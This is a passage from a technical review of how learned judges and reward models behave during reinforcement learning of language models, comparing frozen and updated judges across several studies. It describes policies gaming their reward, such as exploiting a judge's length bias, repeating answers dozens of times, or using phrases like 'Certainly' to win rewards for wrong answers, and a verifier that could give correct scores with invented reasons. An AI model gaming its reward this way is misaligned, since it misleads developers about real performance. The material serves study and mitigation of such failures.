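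The system reduced hallucinations by 58% compared with the original model. Only 10 points came from the policy itself making fewer false claims. Another 35 came from more accurate text following repairs inserted into the answer, and 13 came from the repairs themselves, after subtracting the damage they caused. With the same detector and inserted repairs, the untrained model reduced hallucinations by about 31%, so the 58% reflects both training and a monitor that must keep running. Gemini also graded the final answers, so any consistent mistakes it made in the training labels could go unnoticed in the results.

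Without inserted repairs, the policy made 63.4 claims per answer, compared with 63.6 before training, so it didn't avoid false alarms by becoming vague. This is a weak test, though, because the reward compared responses to the same flagged claim and didn't directly penalise making claims.

Inserted repairs caused a different problem in about 3% of answers. In one answer about *Silverthorne Lumber Co. v. United States*, a real court case, the policy wrongly said it knew of no such case. It then kept discussing the case and retracting what it had just written.

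An earlier version of the experiment used an accepting judge instead of the probes. Gemma's written verdicts served as the reward, and the policy hallucinated more after training. Prasad and colleagues attribute this to the judge's inability to tell good repairs from bad ones, but they did not repeat this run with the final method.

### Missed faults and invented faults

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes a trade-off between missed faults and false alarms in CriticGPT, an OpenAI model that writes critiques of code. Contractors hid bugs in model-written programs and ranked critiques of the result, and OpenAI trained the critic on those rankings. CriticGPT caught more of the hidden bugs than human reviewers did, but it also reported more bugs that didn't exist. Critiques that listed more problems were more likely to include both the real bug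 and a spurious one.

The researchers made this trade-off adjustable. A search procedure generated 28 candidate critiques and chose among them using a quality score plus a bonus for each problem listed. With a larger bonus, the chosen critiques identified more real faults but also invented more false ones. Contractors who edited the critic's output achieved a better balance than the models did at any setting, mainly by deleting false complaints.

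McAleese and colleagues also ran the critic on ChatGPT training data that a reviewer had rated "flawless". When the critic alleged a problem, a second reviewer who saw the critique agreed that it was serious in 24% of cases. Without critiques, second reviewers gave similarly poor ratings to only 6% of such answers. The critic was therefore useful even though most of its complaints did not reveal a serious problem, as expected when serious faults are rare.

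They did not find out which balance would train the best policy, because they considered it too expensive to collect data and train separately for each setting.

*DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) later used a fault-finder directly as the reward. It trained a verifier to list the faults in a mathematical proof and score it 0, 0.5 or 1, then trained a policy on those scores. At first, the verifier's own reward depended only on whether its score matched an expert's, so it could earn full reward by giving a flawed proof the right score for an invented reason. The invented reason would not change the proof's reward, but it would mislead a policy that used the list to revise its work.

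Shao and colleagues added a second model, the meta-verifier, to check whether the faults the verifier reports exist and justify its score. The average quality of the verifier's analyses, as measured by the meta-verifier, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, with no loss of scoring accuracy. But the meta-verifier's scores had already been part of the verifier's reward, so some of the rise could come from the verifier learning to satisfy the meta-verifier without writing better analyses.

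The same check keeps false alarms from accumulating when many reviews are combined. Suppose one review finds a real fault half the time and invents one in a good proof 10% of the time. Eight independent reviews would find the real fault 99.6% of the time, but at least one would raise a false alarm on 57% of good proofs. If the check confirms 95% of real faults and 5% of invented ones, the eight reviews still find 99.4% of real faults, and false alarms fall to 4% of good proofs. Reviews by the same model probably share mistakes, so the actual benefit would be smaller. RLAC, another training method, also uses an outside validator to check each alleged fault.

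Shao and colleagues used this approach to label new proofs for training the verifier, and in the last two rounds it replaced human labelling entirely. Expert graders found that the final policy, with extensive search and checking at test time, solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. This is good evidence that training with a fault-finder can produce a strong policy, but the reported results don't show how much the policy gained from fewer false alarms.

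## Is it better to freeze the judge or update it?

Shao and colleagues retrained DeepSeekMath-V2's verifier on new proofs as the policy improved, but most of the experiments so far kept the judge frozen. A frozen judge gives the policy a fixed objective. It wrongly accepts the same outputs throughout training, so the policy has all that time to find the errors and keep exploiting them. Freezing the judge does let developers compare rewards from different stages of training.

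An updated judge can learn to reject exploits that the policy has found. However, each update changes the objective, so a rising reward curve may mean that the policy has improved or that the judge has become more lenient. Retraining can also teach the judge new errors or make it forget how to recognise old exploits.

### How far can a policy follow a frozen judge?

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023) gave the standard account of the frozen case in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They needed a true score for every output, so they let a large "gold" reward model stand in for human judgement. They trained smaller reward models on its labels, froze them and trained policies to maximise their scores. The frozen model's score kept rising, while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. For reinforcement learning, they fitted the gold score with

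R(d) = d·(α − β·log d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence between the trained policy and the starting one, so it measures how far training has moved the policy. The constant α reflects how useful the frozen model is at first, and β reflects how quickly its errors take over. The gain peaks where the derivative is zero, at log d = α/β − 1. It falls back to zero at log d = α/β, where d is about 2.7 times its value at the peak. Larger reward models and more labels gave better results, but the gain still rose and then fell.

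A frozen judge can therefore be useful for a limited amount of training, if someone measures true performance and stops training before it falls. The false-positive rate rose in all 12 of Wang's frozen pairs, which is consistent with this.

### Where do the new labels come from?

A judge can reliably unlearn a false positive only if its new training data contain information that the old judge lacked. Developers can get such data in several ways:

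- They can run a trusted check on the policy's newest outputs. These oracle labels target the current policy's mistakes, but they require a check that works on those outputs.
- They can train the judge to distinguish expert demonstrations from the policy's outputs. Nobody has to grade the policy's work, but a correct output in an unusual style then counts as a bad example.
- They can have a learned model allege a specific fault and let an outside validator check only that allegation. This costs less than checking everything, but it misses any fault that the model doesn't allege.
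- They can use the verdicts of the policy itself or of a copy. These labels are cheap, but a false positive enters the training data as a good example, so retraining can reinforce it.

### A full update cycle with oracle labels

*Backpropagating Verifier Rewards Through Continuous Flow Language Models* (Han, Hu and Liu, 2026) provides the most dramatic comparison. Its policy is a flow language model with 105 million parameters. The model starts from random noise, refines numerical representations of all the tokens over 64 steps, and turns them into words only at the end. In the Game24 task, it must combine four numbers to make 24, and a program checks the answer.

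The judge is a copy of the policy with a small added network, called the head. It reads a half-finished answer and predicts whether the final answer will pass. This report treats it as a judge because the policy learns directly to maximise its output, although Han and colleagues call it a critic and it estimates future reward.

Because a half-finished answer consists of numbers, the algorithm can calculate which small changes would raise the judge's prediction, and it adjusts the policy to make them. This gives the policy much more information than the judge's score alone, but it probably also helps the policy find the judge's errors faster.

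Han and colleagues first trained the judge on 16,000 labelled attempts. When they used it to pick one of eight attempts at a problem, its choice was correct 94% of the time, compared with about 55% for a random choice. Training then repeated this cycle 1,500 times:

1. The policy begins answers to 32 problems and stops partway, at a randomly chosen step between 8 and 40. The algorithm updates the policy to raise the judge's prediction.
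2. The updated policy answers 32 fresh problems in full. The program checks the answers, and the algorithm stores each answer's state at step 40 with a pass or fail label. It keeps the newest 16,384 examples.
3. The judge's head trains on two batches of 64 stored examples, while the rest of the judge stays fixed.
4. Every ten cycles, the algorithm measures the judge's AUC on the newest 256 examples. If it is below 0.9, the head trains for eight extra steps before the policy moves again.

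The table compares this recipe with two variants. The policy solved 44.0% of test problems at the start.

| Part of the judge that changes | Best accuracy | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None (frozen judge) | 49.3% | 0.5% |
| Head only | 58.2% | 57.5% |
| Whole judge | 49.7% | 49.3% |

With the frozen judge, accuracy rose briefly and then collapsed. Between cycles 250 and 1,500, the judge's average output on the training batch rose from about 3 logits (a predicted success rate of about 95%) to over 80 (near certainty), while the batch's true success rate fell from 78% to zero. Training the frozen judge on more attempts beforehand did not prevent the collapse.

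Refitting the head used 48,000 fresh oracle labels over the run, three times as many as the original training, and the frozen judge was trained on none of them. So the experiment shows that updating with fresh labels can prevent a collapse, but not how well a frozen judge would have done if it had been trained on the same number of labels before the run.

Refitting alone was not enough either. In three other runs, Han and colleagues refitted the head but weakened the judge by removing part of its input, skipping the fine-tuning of its copied network, or starting that network from random values. All three policies collapsed to between 4% and 13%, even though the judge without fine-tuning had picked a correct attempt 82% of the time before training. On Sudoku, the policies declined from their peaks while the refitted judges' AUC stayed high, so the AUC check did not detect the decline.

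Han and colleagues also tested how far a judge remains useful without refitting by moving the starting policy once in the direction the judge favoured. Moving it half as far as a full training run would move it raised Game24 accuracy by 4.4 points. Moving it the full distance changed accuracy by −1.2 points, with an interval that includes zero. On Countdown, a similar arithmetic task, the full distance still raised accuracy by 3.9 points, so how soon a frozen judge stops helping depends on the task.

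### When the judge supplies only part of the reward

An independent check on the final answer limits what a policy can gain by exploiting a judge. In *Generative Adversarial Reasoner* (GAR), Liu, Ye and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter maths model on the sum of two scores. The model earned 1 point for a correct final answer and up to 1 more for the share of its reasoning that a judge marked as sound. The judge, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, accepted or rejected each slice of roughly 320 tokens.

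Liu and colleagues updated the judge with two kinds of label. One rewarded it for distinguishing slices of reference solutions from slices written by the policy, and the other rewarded it when its verdicts on the slices matched whether the final answer was correct. The table gives accuracy on two years of AIME, an American maths competition.

| Source of the policy's reward | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
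|---|---|---|
| No further training | 54.0 | 38.0 |
| Final answer only | 56.3 | 40.7 |
| Final answer and frozen judge | 58.6 | 42.0 |
| Final answer and judge updated on answer correctness | 59.4 | 42.8 |
| Final answer and judge updated on reference solutions | 60.2 | 43.3 |
| Final answer and judge updated on both | 61.3 | 44.3 |

Updating added 2.7 and 2.3 points to the frozen judge's results, each less than one problem on a 30-problem exam. The choice of frozen judge mattered almost as much. An off-the-shelf judge of the same size, without training in the slice format, led to scores of 56.7 and 40.4. The updated judge also had extra labels and training, so this comparison was also unequal.

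Both kinds of label contain errors. A correct answer can follow a faulty step, and the policy can write a sound step that the reference comparison treats as a negative example. The policy also learns style from the comparison. When Liu and colleagues trained a version of the system on reasoning written by Gemini, a Google model, human experts' success rate at telling the policy's reasoning from Gemini's fell from 82.3% to 55.9%, where guessing gives 50%. A judge that rewards an expert's style can accept a wrong step written in that style, and the final-answer score keeps such steps from receiving full marks.

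PRIME, a method by Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025), also combines a judge with a check on the final answer. It updates the judge using the correctness of the policy's new answers, and uses the judge to reward individual tokens. Cui and colleagues report that a frozen judge started out accurate but became less so as the policy changed, while the updated judge became more accurate. PRIME needs labels throughout training. *Unlocking the Critic* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) aims to remove that requirement by freezing the judge.

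### When the learned model writes criticism

Two other comparisons favour updating, but in both, the updated model doesn't decide the reward by itself. *No More Stale Feedback* (Li, Jiang et al., 2026) introduced ECHO, which trains a policy and a critique writer together on interactive tasks such as online shopping and simulated science experiments. The policy attempts a task, and an outside scorer grades the attempt. The critique writer then produces eight critiques, and the policy makes a new attempt after each one. The scorer grades these too, and the grades train both models.

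The critique writer earns a reward for the improvement from the old score s₀ to the new score s₁:

g = ln((1 − s₀ + 0.1) / (1 − s₁ + 0.1))

An improvement from 0.90 to 0.95 earns 0.29, while one from 0.10 to 0.15 earns 0.05. The formula therefore favours critiques that find the last faults in a good attempt.

Li and colleagues repeated the training with a frozen critique writer and with GRPO alone, which used no critiques.

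| Task | Qwen3-4B: GRPO alone | Frozen | Updated | Qwen2.5-7B: GRPO alone | Frozen | Updated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop (shopping) | 82.4 | 83.6 | 90.0 | 83.6 | 85.0 | 90.0 |
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 87.5 | 85.8 | 91.3 | 89.5 | 92.5 | 93.8 |
| SciWorld (science) | 79.1 | 68.6 | 82.9 | 81.2 | 72.2 | 85.6 |
| DeepSearch (web research) | 33.3 | 40.3 | 47.3 | 42.3 | 42.5 | 46.8 |

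Updating the judge worked better than freezing it in all eight comparisons, by an average of 8.3 points for the smaller model and 6.0 for the larger. Li and colleagues' table lists the smaller model's average gain as 9.25, which doesn't match the individual scores in the table. On SciWorld, critiques from the frozen judge led to worse results than no critiques.

Li and colleagues attribute the difference to staleness, because a policy's typical mistakes change during training while a frozen critique writer keeps addressing the old ones. Consistent with this, the frozen version looked strong early on WebShop and then fell behind. But the critique writer starts from the same general model as the policy, so the frozen version apparently never learned to write useful critiques for these tasks. Training a critique writer first and then freezing it would separate staleness from lack of training.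 Most importantly, the outside scorer set the reward in every arm, so the results are about keeping critiques current and don't directly test the effect of false positives in a reward.

*RLAC* (2025) is closer to the question because its critic chooses which part of an output gets checked. When the policy writes a biography, the critic picks one claim that is likely to be wrong, and a validator checks it against Wikipedia. If the claim is wrong, the critic gets a reward of 1 and the policy gets 0. If it is right, the rewards are reversed. For code, the critic proposes a test case instead.

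A false positive occurs when the output has a fault but the critic picks something else to check. If a frozen critic always checks birth dates, the policy can learn to get birth dates right and still invent prizes. Updating the critic on the validator's results trains it to check the prizes instead. *RLAC* reports in its abstract that updated critics were more effective than fixed ones.

The main results also include a different kind of fixed judge, a reward model called ArmoRM that scores the whole text without checking any claims. For eight-sentence biographies by Qwen3-8B, the share of correct facts was 0.653 before training, 0.723 after training with ArmoRM and 0.889 with the updated critic. For four-sentence biographies, ArmoRM lowered the share from 0.696 to 0.654. These results don't count as evidence for updating, because the judges also differ in that only the critic's rewards came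 from checked facts. FactScore served as both the validator and the final measure, so any consistent mistakes it makes could go unnoticed.

### A frozen judge whose ranking held

Li and colleagues' *Unlocking the Critic* is the best evidence that a frozen judge can last. They trained a 4-billion-parameter maths model using PPO, which also trains a value function to predict whether an answer will be correct. After 800 steps and 563,200 answers labelled by a rule-based checker, they froze the value function and used its prediction at the end of each new answer as the reward.

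The raw prediction favoured short answers, even among answers to the same problem with the same outcome. Li and colleagues therefore subtracted a correction for length and then accepted every answer above a threshold:

reward = 1 if v − b(length) > τ, otherwise 0

They fitted the correction b and the threshold τ once, on 512 labelled answers. The resulting judge agreed with the checker on 93.4% of them, and the number it accepted equalled the number that were correct. It therefore made as many false positives as false negatives, so its FPR was about 7% and its recall about 94%.

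Three policies trained on this reward for 310 to 378 steps without collapsing. Li and colleagues rescored the answers from two of these runs at several points and found no clear change in the judge's AUC over 310 steps. But the acceptance rate exceeded the true success rate by 0.5 to 1.0 percentage points at the start and by 4.5 to 5.4 points at step 300. They attribute the increase to the threshold, which admitted more false positives as the policy changed.

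These figures imply a false positive rate of at least about 10% by then, and of 17% to 19% if false negatives were still as common as at the start. True success on the training problems rose by only one or two points. At least about two thirds of the rise in reward was therefore not matched by more correct answers, which means the policy had begun to exploit the judge, though slowly.

The stable AUC is also weaker evidence than it seems, because it apparently pools answers to different problems, and a judge can raise a pooled AUC by recognising which problems are hard. In a separate test, the judge reached a pooled AUC of 0.96 from only the first 256 tokens of each answer, though its AUC among attempts at the same problem was 0.53, barely better than chance. With complete answers, its AUC within a problem was about 0.84. The pooled AUC could therefore stay stable even if the judge got worse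 at telling good attempts at the same problem from bad ones.

After 300 steps, one of the policies trained with a frozen judge averaged 41.1% on four benchmarks, compared with 41.8% for a policy trained on the checker's verdicts and 40.0% for the starting model. The frozen judge did nearly as well as the checker, but neither policy had improved much. The two runs also don't compare a frozen judge with an updated one. PPO kept updating the value function in the checker run but used it only as a baseline, so the runs differed in the source of the reward as well as in whether the value function changed.

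Freezing the judge cut the time per training step by 28% because the algorithm no longer had to train a second model. The preparation had already taken about 900 GPU-hours, more than three times the 281 needed for 300 steps with the frozen judge. However, it also produced the starting policy.

### The same frozen judge without a threshold

Li and colleagues trained four more policies with the judge's score itself as the reward, using no threshold and different strengths of length correction. Each policy's accuracy on AIME 2026 peaked and then declined. With the strongest length correction, accuracy rose from about 21% to 29.2%, the best single result in the study, and ended at 16.2%. Peaks on a 30-problem exam are partly luck, but this one remained the highest after adjusting for picking the best of many evaluations.

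The direction of drift depended on the correction. Answers became 35% shorter without any correction, while with the strongest they became 34% longer, until nearly all of them reached the length limit. Under a continuous reward, any increase in score increases the reward, so the policy can gain reward by following any remaining preference for length. With a threshold, raising the score of an already accepted answer doesn't increase the reward.

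However, the threshold was not enough on its own. Without the length correction, answers became 20% shorter within 100 steps and accuracy fell by 4 points. So the stable runs depended on Li and colleagues having found the length bias before training. A frozen judge makes such a search possible, because a bias measured before training remains during it, but the search has to find every bias the policy can exploit.

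Monitoring the judge's average score would not have caught the worst decline. In the run with the strongest correction, the average raw score stayed within 0.075 of the true success rate on training problems throughout, while accuracy on held-out problems fell. By step 250, the policy restated its answer 68 times per response on average, up from about twice at the start.

### When joint updating causes collapse

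The clearest case against updating is *Prism* by Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026). They trained models that produce text and images together, such as an illustrated recipe. The model writes a sequence of text passages and pictures, and a frozen copy of the starting model judges the text and the pictures separately. Its two verdicts decide what happens next:

- If both are reliable, the model trains to reconstruct the text from the pictures.
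- If only the text is reliable, a frozen copy makes new pictures from it, and the model trains on the corrected sequence.
- If only the pictures are reliable, a frozen copy rewrites the text to match them.
- If neither is reliable, training makes the original text less likely.

The judge therefore decides only the routing, and the rest is supervised training without a reward. A false positive still does harm, because the model learns from a faulty passage or picture as if it were correct. Another frozen copy checks each corrected sequence before the model trains on it.

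Training improved two models when the copies that did the judging, rewriting and checking were frozen. One model's score on GenEval, a test of image generation, rose from 85.8 to 89.2, and the other's rose from 76.5 to 78.3. Both models also improved on tests of image understanding. Training collapsed when the copies changed along with the policy.

That result doesn't isolate the judge's effect, since the models that produced and checked the training examples changed at the same time. But the set-up shows why updating the judge can remove a safeguard. Prism has no outside labels. If the policy gets worse, a frozen copy keeps the starting model's ability to detect the decline, while an updated copy gets worse too.

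### How an updated judge can forget old failures

Updating a judge only on recent outputs is risky, even with correct labels. Suppose a policy learns to earn rewards for wrong answers by using the word "Certainly", as in Egashira and colleagues' experiments, and the developer retrains the judge until it rejects those answers. The policy then stops using the word. If the judge trains only on the newest outputs, nothing penalises it for accepting wrong answers with "Certainly" again. It may start to do so as it learns to reject other tricks, and the policy may then rediscover the word.

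Persistent negatives are meant to prevent this. The developer keeps confirmed bad outputs from earlier in training and includes some of them in every update of the judge. If the judge begins to accept an old trick, its error on these examples rises and the update pushes it back toward rejecting that trick.

Keeping a long history slows the response to new tricks. Han and colleagues' store of 16,384 examples covers 512 cycles. If a new trick appeared in half of the policy's outputs for 20 cycles, it would account for 320 examples, or 2% of the store. The head trains on 128 examples per cycle, so only two or three would show the trick. A store covering only those 20 cycles would supply 64, but it would drop each failure after 20 cycles. Reserving a quarter of each batch for persistent negatives and filling the rest from the last 20 cycles would give 32 examples of old failures and 48 of the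 new one.

Han and colleagues kept old examples for another reason, to have enough data for refitting, and they discarded the oldest ones. The label on a finished wrong answer stays correct, so that example can be kept forever. But their judge scores half-finished answers, and whether one of those ends in success depends on the policy that completes it. The current policy may succeed from a point where an older policy failed, so keeping the old failure forever could teach the judge a false negative.

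The developer should also keep good outputs from earlier policies. If every old example in the training set is bad, the judge can learn to reject anything that resembles an earlier policy's work. GAR's reference solutions provide a fixed supply of good examples, though not in the policy's own style.

### Does the source of the labels explain the results?

The comparisons divide neatly by the source of the new labels. Updating helped where the labels contained outside information and failed where they didn't.

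| System | What the learned model supplies | New information when it is updated | Better version | Other differences between the arms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flow language model | The whole training signal | Oracle labels on fresh outputs | Updated | 48,000 extra labels |
| GAR | Part of the reward | Reference solutions and final answers | Updated | Extra labels and training |
| ECHO | Written critiques | Scores from outside | Updated | Extra training of the critique writer |
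| RLAC | The claim or test to check | An outside validator's results | Updated | Extra training of the critic |
| Prism | A routing decision | None from outside | Frozen | Rewriting and checking models also changed |

Moya and colleagues' proof about monitors gives good reason to expect this division. Retraining a judge only on its own verdicts and the policy's data may change its verdicts, but it provides no reliable way to distinguish a correction from a new mistake.

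However, Prism is the only system in the table without outside labels, and it differs from the others in its role, training method and use of images. DeepSeekMath-V2 is a partial counterexample. Its policy ended up strong even though only models labelled the new proofs in the verifier's last two rounds of retraining. But those labels were based on many checked reviews, and the models had already been trained on human labels. So labels made by models don't always cause collapse, at least when the labelling process is more reliable than a single verdict.

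Outside labels don't guarantee success either. Han and colleagues' three weakened judges received correct labels throughout, and the policies trained with them still collapsed. Retraining the whole judge on the same kind of labels gained about 5 points, compared with 14 for retraining only the head. Results also depend on how good the judge's features are at the start and how much of the judge is updated. Updating changes a judge's accuracy as well as its stability, so none of these comparisons isolates the effect of judge change.

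The results in favour of updating also come from tasks whose answers are unusually easy to check. A program could check every Game24 answer, and GAR had an answer key for every maths problem. Developers often use a judge because they have no such check. They can then label only a small share of the policy's outputs, and could use those labels either to retrain the judge or directly as rewards.

In one run of *Unlocking the Critic*, Li and colleagues kept the judge frozen and replaced its verdict with the checker's on a random half of the answers. On the other half, the acceptance rate ended 2.6 points above the true success rate, about half the gap in the runs without labels. They did not try using the same labels to update the judge, so the experiment doesn't show which use would have helped more.

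## How can a changing judge be told apart from an imprecise one?

Retraining a judge can change both its accuracy and the consistency of its verdicts over time, so comparing the final scores of a run with a frozen judge and a run with an updated one can't separate the two effects. If the policy does better with the updated judge, the judge may have made fewer mistakes, or its mistakes may have changed too often for the policy to exploit. A worse result could mean that the judge became less accurate or that its changing verdicts pushed the policy back and forth.

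Researchers also use "non-stationary" in different senses. Gupta and Joshi conclude that verifier error is non-stationary, but part of their evidence comes from a fixed judge scoring outputs from different models. The judge's verdict on any given output stayed the same, so this is policy shift rather than judge change. The distinction matters because retraining a judge can correct the effects of policy shift but is also the usual cause of judge change.

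### Precision can hold steady while the judge fails

Suppose a developer checks a judge early and late in training and finds these rates.

| | Early | Late |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Recall | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| False-positive rate | 0.30 | 0.95 |
| Precision | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| J | 0.65 | 0 |

Precision has risen slightly, even though the judge late in training accepts 95% of outputs whether they are good or bad. Its precision now equals the base rate of good outputs, which rose as the policy improved and so hid the judge's failure. An unchanged judge can just as easily appear to have become worse, because its precision falls when the policy moves on to harder prompts and a smaller share of its outputs are good.

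J shows that the judge is failing, but not why. If the judge was frozen, the outputs or the prompts must have changed. If the developer retrained the judge, the new version may be worse, the new outputs may be harder to judge, or both may be true.

### One judge and fifteen policies

A judge's error rates can change greatly when only the outputs it judges change. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 language models judge solutions written by all 15, and compared the verdicts with known answers. The judges reasoned in writing and saw no reference answer. On maths problems, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong solutions by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those by the much stronger Qwen3-32B. With the same parameters and instructions, its FPR was therefore 32% on Llama-3.1-8B's solutions and 83% on Qwen3-32B's. Even with perfect recall, its J on the stronger model's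 solutions could not exceed 0.17.

Zhou and colleagues made this comparison on problems that every model had got wrong at least once, so the difference isn't simply due to the stronger model failing on different problems. They found that weaker models more often make surface errors, such as contradicting themselves, which a judge can spot without solving the problem. Stronger models tend to make one early mistake and then reason consistently from it.

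These were 15 separate models rather than stages of one training run, so the result shows how far policy shift could go but not how far it usually goes. The judge and the stronger model also both come from the Qwen family, which may explain part of the gap, since Zhou and colleagues cite concurrent work in which judging across families was particularly effective. Family resemblance can't explain the general pattern, which held for nearly all the judges and in three subject areas. During reinforcement learning itself, the false-positive rates of Wang's frozen judges rose in all 12 pairs, though this was tested only on grade-school maths.

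Recall also depends on the prompts, and it fell steadily as problems got harder. Judges often solved the problem themselves and compared answers, and on hard problems, 39.1% of the wrongful rejections contained a mistake in the judge's own solution. A training schedule that moves from easy to hard prompts can therefore lower recall even if the judge stays the same, so any test for judge change has to use the same prompts throughout.

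### Cross-scoring

A developer can separate judge change from policy shift by pairing old and new versions of each model:

1. Save copies of the judge and the policy at several points in training, including the judge's instructions and any acceptance threshold.
2. Choose a fixed set of prompts that neither model trains on, and sample outputs to them from every saved policy.
3. Label each output as good or bad using a trusted check, or people who can't see the judge's verdicts.
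4. Have every saved judge score every output, and calculate the recall and FPR for each pairing.

Each output needs only one label, however many judges score it, so adding another saved judge costs computation but no further labelling.

The following false-positive rates are invented.

| | Old policy's outputs | New policy's outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Old judge | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| New judge | 0.25 | 0.35 |

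During training, the developer would see only the old judge on old outputs and the new judge on new ones. The FPR appears to have crept up from 0.30 to 0.35, as if little had happened. Write F(judge, policy) for the rate in each cell. The total change then splits into two parts:

F(new, new) − F(old, old) = [F(old, new) − F(old, old)] + [F(new, new) − F(old, new)]

0.05 = 0.40 − 0.35

The policy shift of +0.40 means the policy had learned to write many more outputs that fool the old judge. The judge change of −0.35 means retraining the judge removed most of that increase.

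The split depends on the order. If we change the judge first and the policy afterwards, the judge change is −0.05 and the policy shift is +0.10. Both calculations are correct, because retraining helped far more on the new outputs than on the old ones. The interaction measures this dependence:

F(new, new) − F(old, new) − F(new, old) + F(old, old) = −0.30

Averaging the two orders gives a policy shift of +0.25 and a judge change of −0.20. These averages sum to the correct total but don't describe either set of outputs, so a study should report all four cells.

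The effect of replacing one judge with another likely depends on which model is being judged. Zhou and colleagues found that GPT-4o caught more wrong answers than the smaller Qwen2.5-7B, but that its lead shrank as the models being judged got stronger.

The same table is needed for recall, since a judge can lower its FPR by rejecting more outputs, both correct and incorrect. Suppose recall on the new outputs is 0.95 for the old judge and 0.60 for the new one, so that J is 0.25 for both judges. Retraining halved the false positives, but if the errors are random, the training signal is no clearer than before.

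Measuring judge change takes fewer labels than measuring policy shift, because both judges score the same texts. Suppose the old judge accepts 30% of 400 bad outputs, the new one accepts 25%, and they disagree on 15%. The 95% interval for the judge change then runs from −0.09 to −0.01. If each judge had scored its own sample of 400, the interval would run from −0.11 to +0.01, and the developer couldn't be sure that anything had changed. Measuring policy shift always requires comparing different outputs, so it gives the wider interval that comes from separate samples.

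A judge that samples its reasoning can also give the same text two different verdicts on the same day. The developer should score each output several times with each version of the judge. A difference between versions is evidence that the judge has changed only when it is larger than the variation within a version.

The same procedure would help with Plesner and colleagues' two judges of Python programs. Having both judges score the saved programs of both policies would show how much of the smaller judge's low precision came from the judge and how much from the policy it had trained.

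Cross-scoring still can't show what would have happened with a frozen judge. In the invented table, the old judge wrongly accepts 70% of the new policy's bad outputs, but that policy trained on the updated judge. A policy trained on the old judge throughout would have produced different outputs, and the old judge would probably have wrongly accepted an even larger share of the bad ones.

### Judge changes that cancel out

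Some judge changes have no effect on training. Suppose retraining turns every score r into a·r + b, where a is positive. A group's mean m becomes a·m + b and its standard deviation s becomes a·s. The advantage under GRPO is then

(a·r + b − a·m − b) / (a·s) = (r − m) / s

which is the same as before. For example, scores of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 give advantages of −1.34, −0.45, +0.45 and +1.34. If the judge becomes more lenient and gives 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, the advantages don't change. The reward curve jumps from 0.50 to 0.75, but the policy gets the same updates. The values of a and b can even differ between prompts, because GRPO normalises each group separately.

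The cancellation fails in several common set-ups:

- If the algorithm subtracts the mean but doesn't divide by the standard deviation, as in Dr. GRPO, a change of scale makes every update larger or smaller.
- If the developer turns scores into verdicts with a fixed threshold, a more lenient judge accepts more outputs.
- If the judge's score is only part of the reward, as in GAR, a change of scale gives it more or less weight relative to the other part.
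- If the judge is updated while it is still scoring a group, the offset applies to only some of the outputs. Eight equally good outputs should all get an advantage of zero. If the new version scores four of them 0.2 higher, those four get +1 and the rest get −1.

Apart from such cases, a change in the judge affects the policy only if it alters how outputs in the same group score relative to each other. A judge with graded scores can do this by changing the gaps between scores, while one that only accepts or rejects has to change which outputs rank above others.

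An accept-or-reject judge that keeps both its false positive rate (FPR) and its false negative rate low can change few of its verdicts, because when two versions disagree about an output, one of them must be wrong. If both versions have an FPR of 2%, they can disagree on at most 4% of bad outputs. False negative rates limit disagreement on good outputs in the same way.

A judge can keep high precision and still change a lot. For example, a judge might never accept a wrong proof but accept only half of the correct ones. Its old version might accept algebraic proofs and its new version geometric proofs. Both versions would have a precision of 1, yet they would rank correct proofs in opposite orders. Training would push the policy towards algebra and then towards geometry, which wastes effort but never rewards a wrong proof. An essay judge could do similar damage by preferring short essays one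 week and long ones the next.

A precise but changing judge does harm by reordering acceptable outputs, which false-positive rates don't measure. A developer can check for this by counting how often the old and new judges rank two outputs for the same prompt in opposite orders.

### Which training runs would separate the causes?

To find out what judge change does to a policy, researchers need to train several policies from the same starting point, with the same prompts and number of steps. Five kinds of run would cover most of the question:

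- **Frozen early:** the policy trains on the judge as it was at the start.
- **Frozen late:** a fresh policy trains from its first step on the final judge from a live run.
- **Live:** the judge retrains on the current policy's outputs.
- **Replay:** a fresh policy trains on the saved judges from a live run, each at the step where it was originally in use.
- **Matched random errors:** the policy trains on oracle verdicts, with random flips that reproduce a judge's measured recall and FPR.

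| Comparison | What it tests | What it leaves confounded |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen early and live | Whether updating helps overall | Accuracy, constancy and adaptation to the policy all differ |
| Frozen early and frozen late | Whether the judge's extra training helps when neither judge changes | The late judge may be better on late outputs but worse on early ones |
| Frozen late and replay | Whether it matters how the judge reached its final version | The earlier versions are usually less accurate too |
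| Replay and live | Whether the judge must adapt to this particular policy | Different policies may find different errors |
| Any judge and its matched random errors | Whether it matters which bad outputs the judge accepts, at equal rates | Errors may be distributed differently across prompts and groups |

Suppose policies reach 40% accuracy when trained with a fixed early judge, 55% with a fixed late judge, and 56% with a judge that is updated during training. Nearly all the benefit of updating then came from having a better judge, which a fixed judge could also have provided. If the fixed late judge had produced only 42%, the benefit would have depended on the judge changing during training.

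The comparisons in the previous section that favoured updating mostly compared an early, frozen version of the judge with one that kept being updated. In Han and colleagues' Game24 experiment, for instance, freezing the final version of the updated judge and training a fresh policy on it would show whether the extra labels alone were enough to prevent the collapse.

A replay run needs a new random seed, because with the same seed and starting policy it would reproduce the live run. Even with new seeds, all the policies may find the same weaknesses in the same order. The saved judges would then correct each weakness at the right time, and replay would do as well as live updating even though adaptation had been essential in the original run. A gap between replay and live updating is therefore more informative than no gap, and either result needs several seeds.

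The rates of the matched errors must change with the judge's error rates. For Wang's frozen judges, random errors fixed at the starting rate would be far too mild. The matched errors should also cluster as the judge's do. Gupta and Joshi cite a study of rule checkers in which failures within groups of eight had a correlation of 0.53, though shared difficulty may explain part of that correlation. Flipping each verdict independently would not reproduce this clustering and would probably do more harm than clustered errors, as it did in Plesner and colleagues' experiments.

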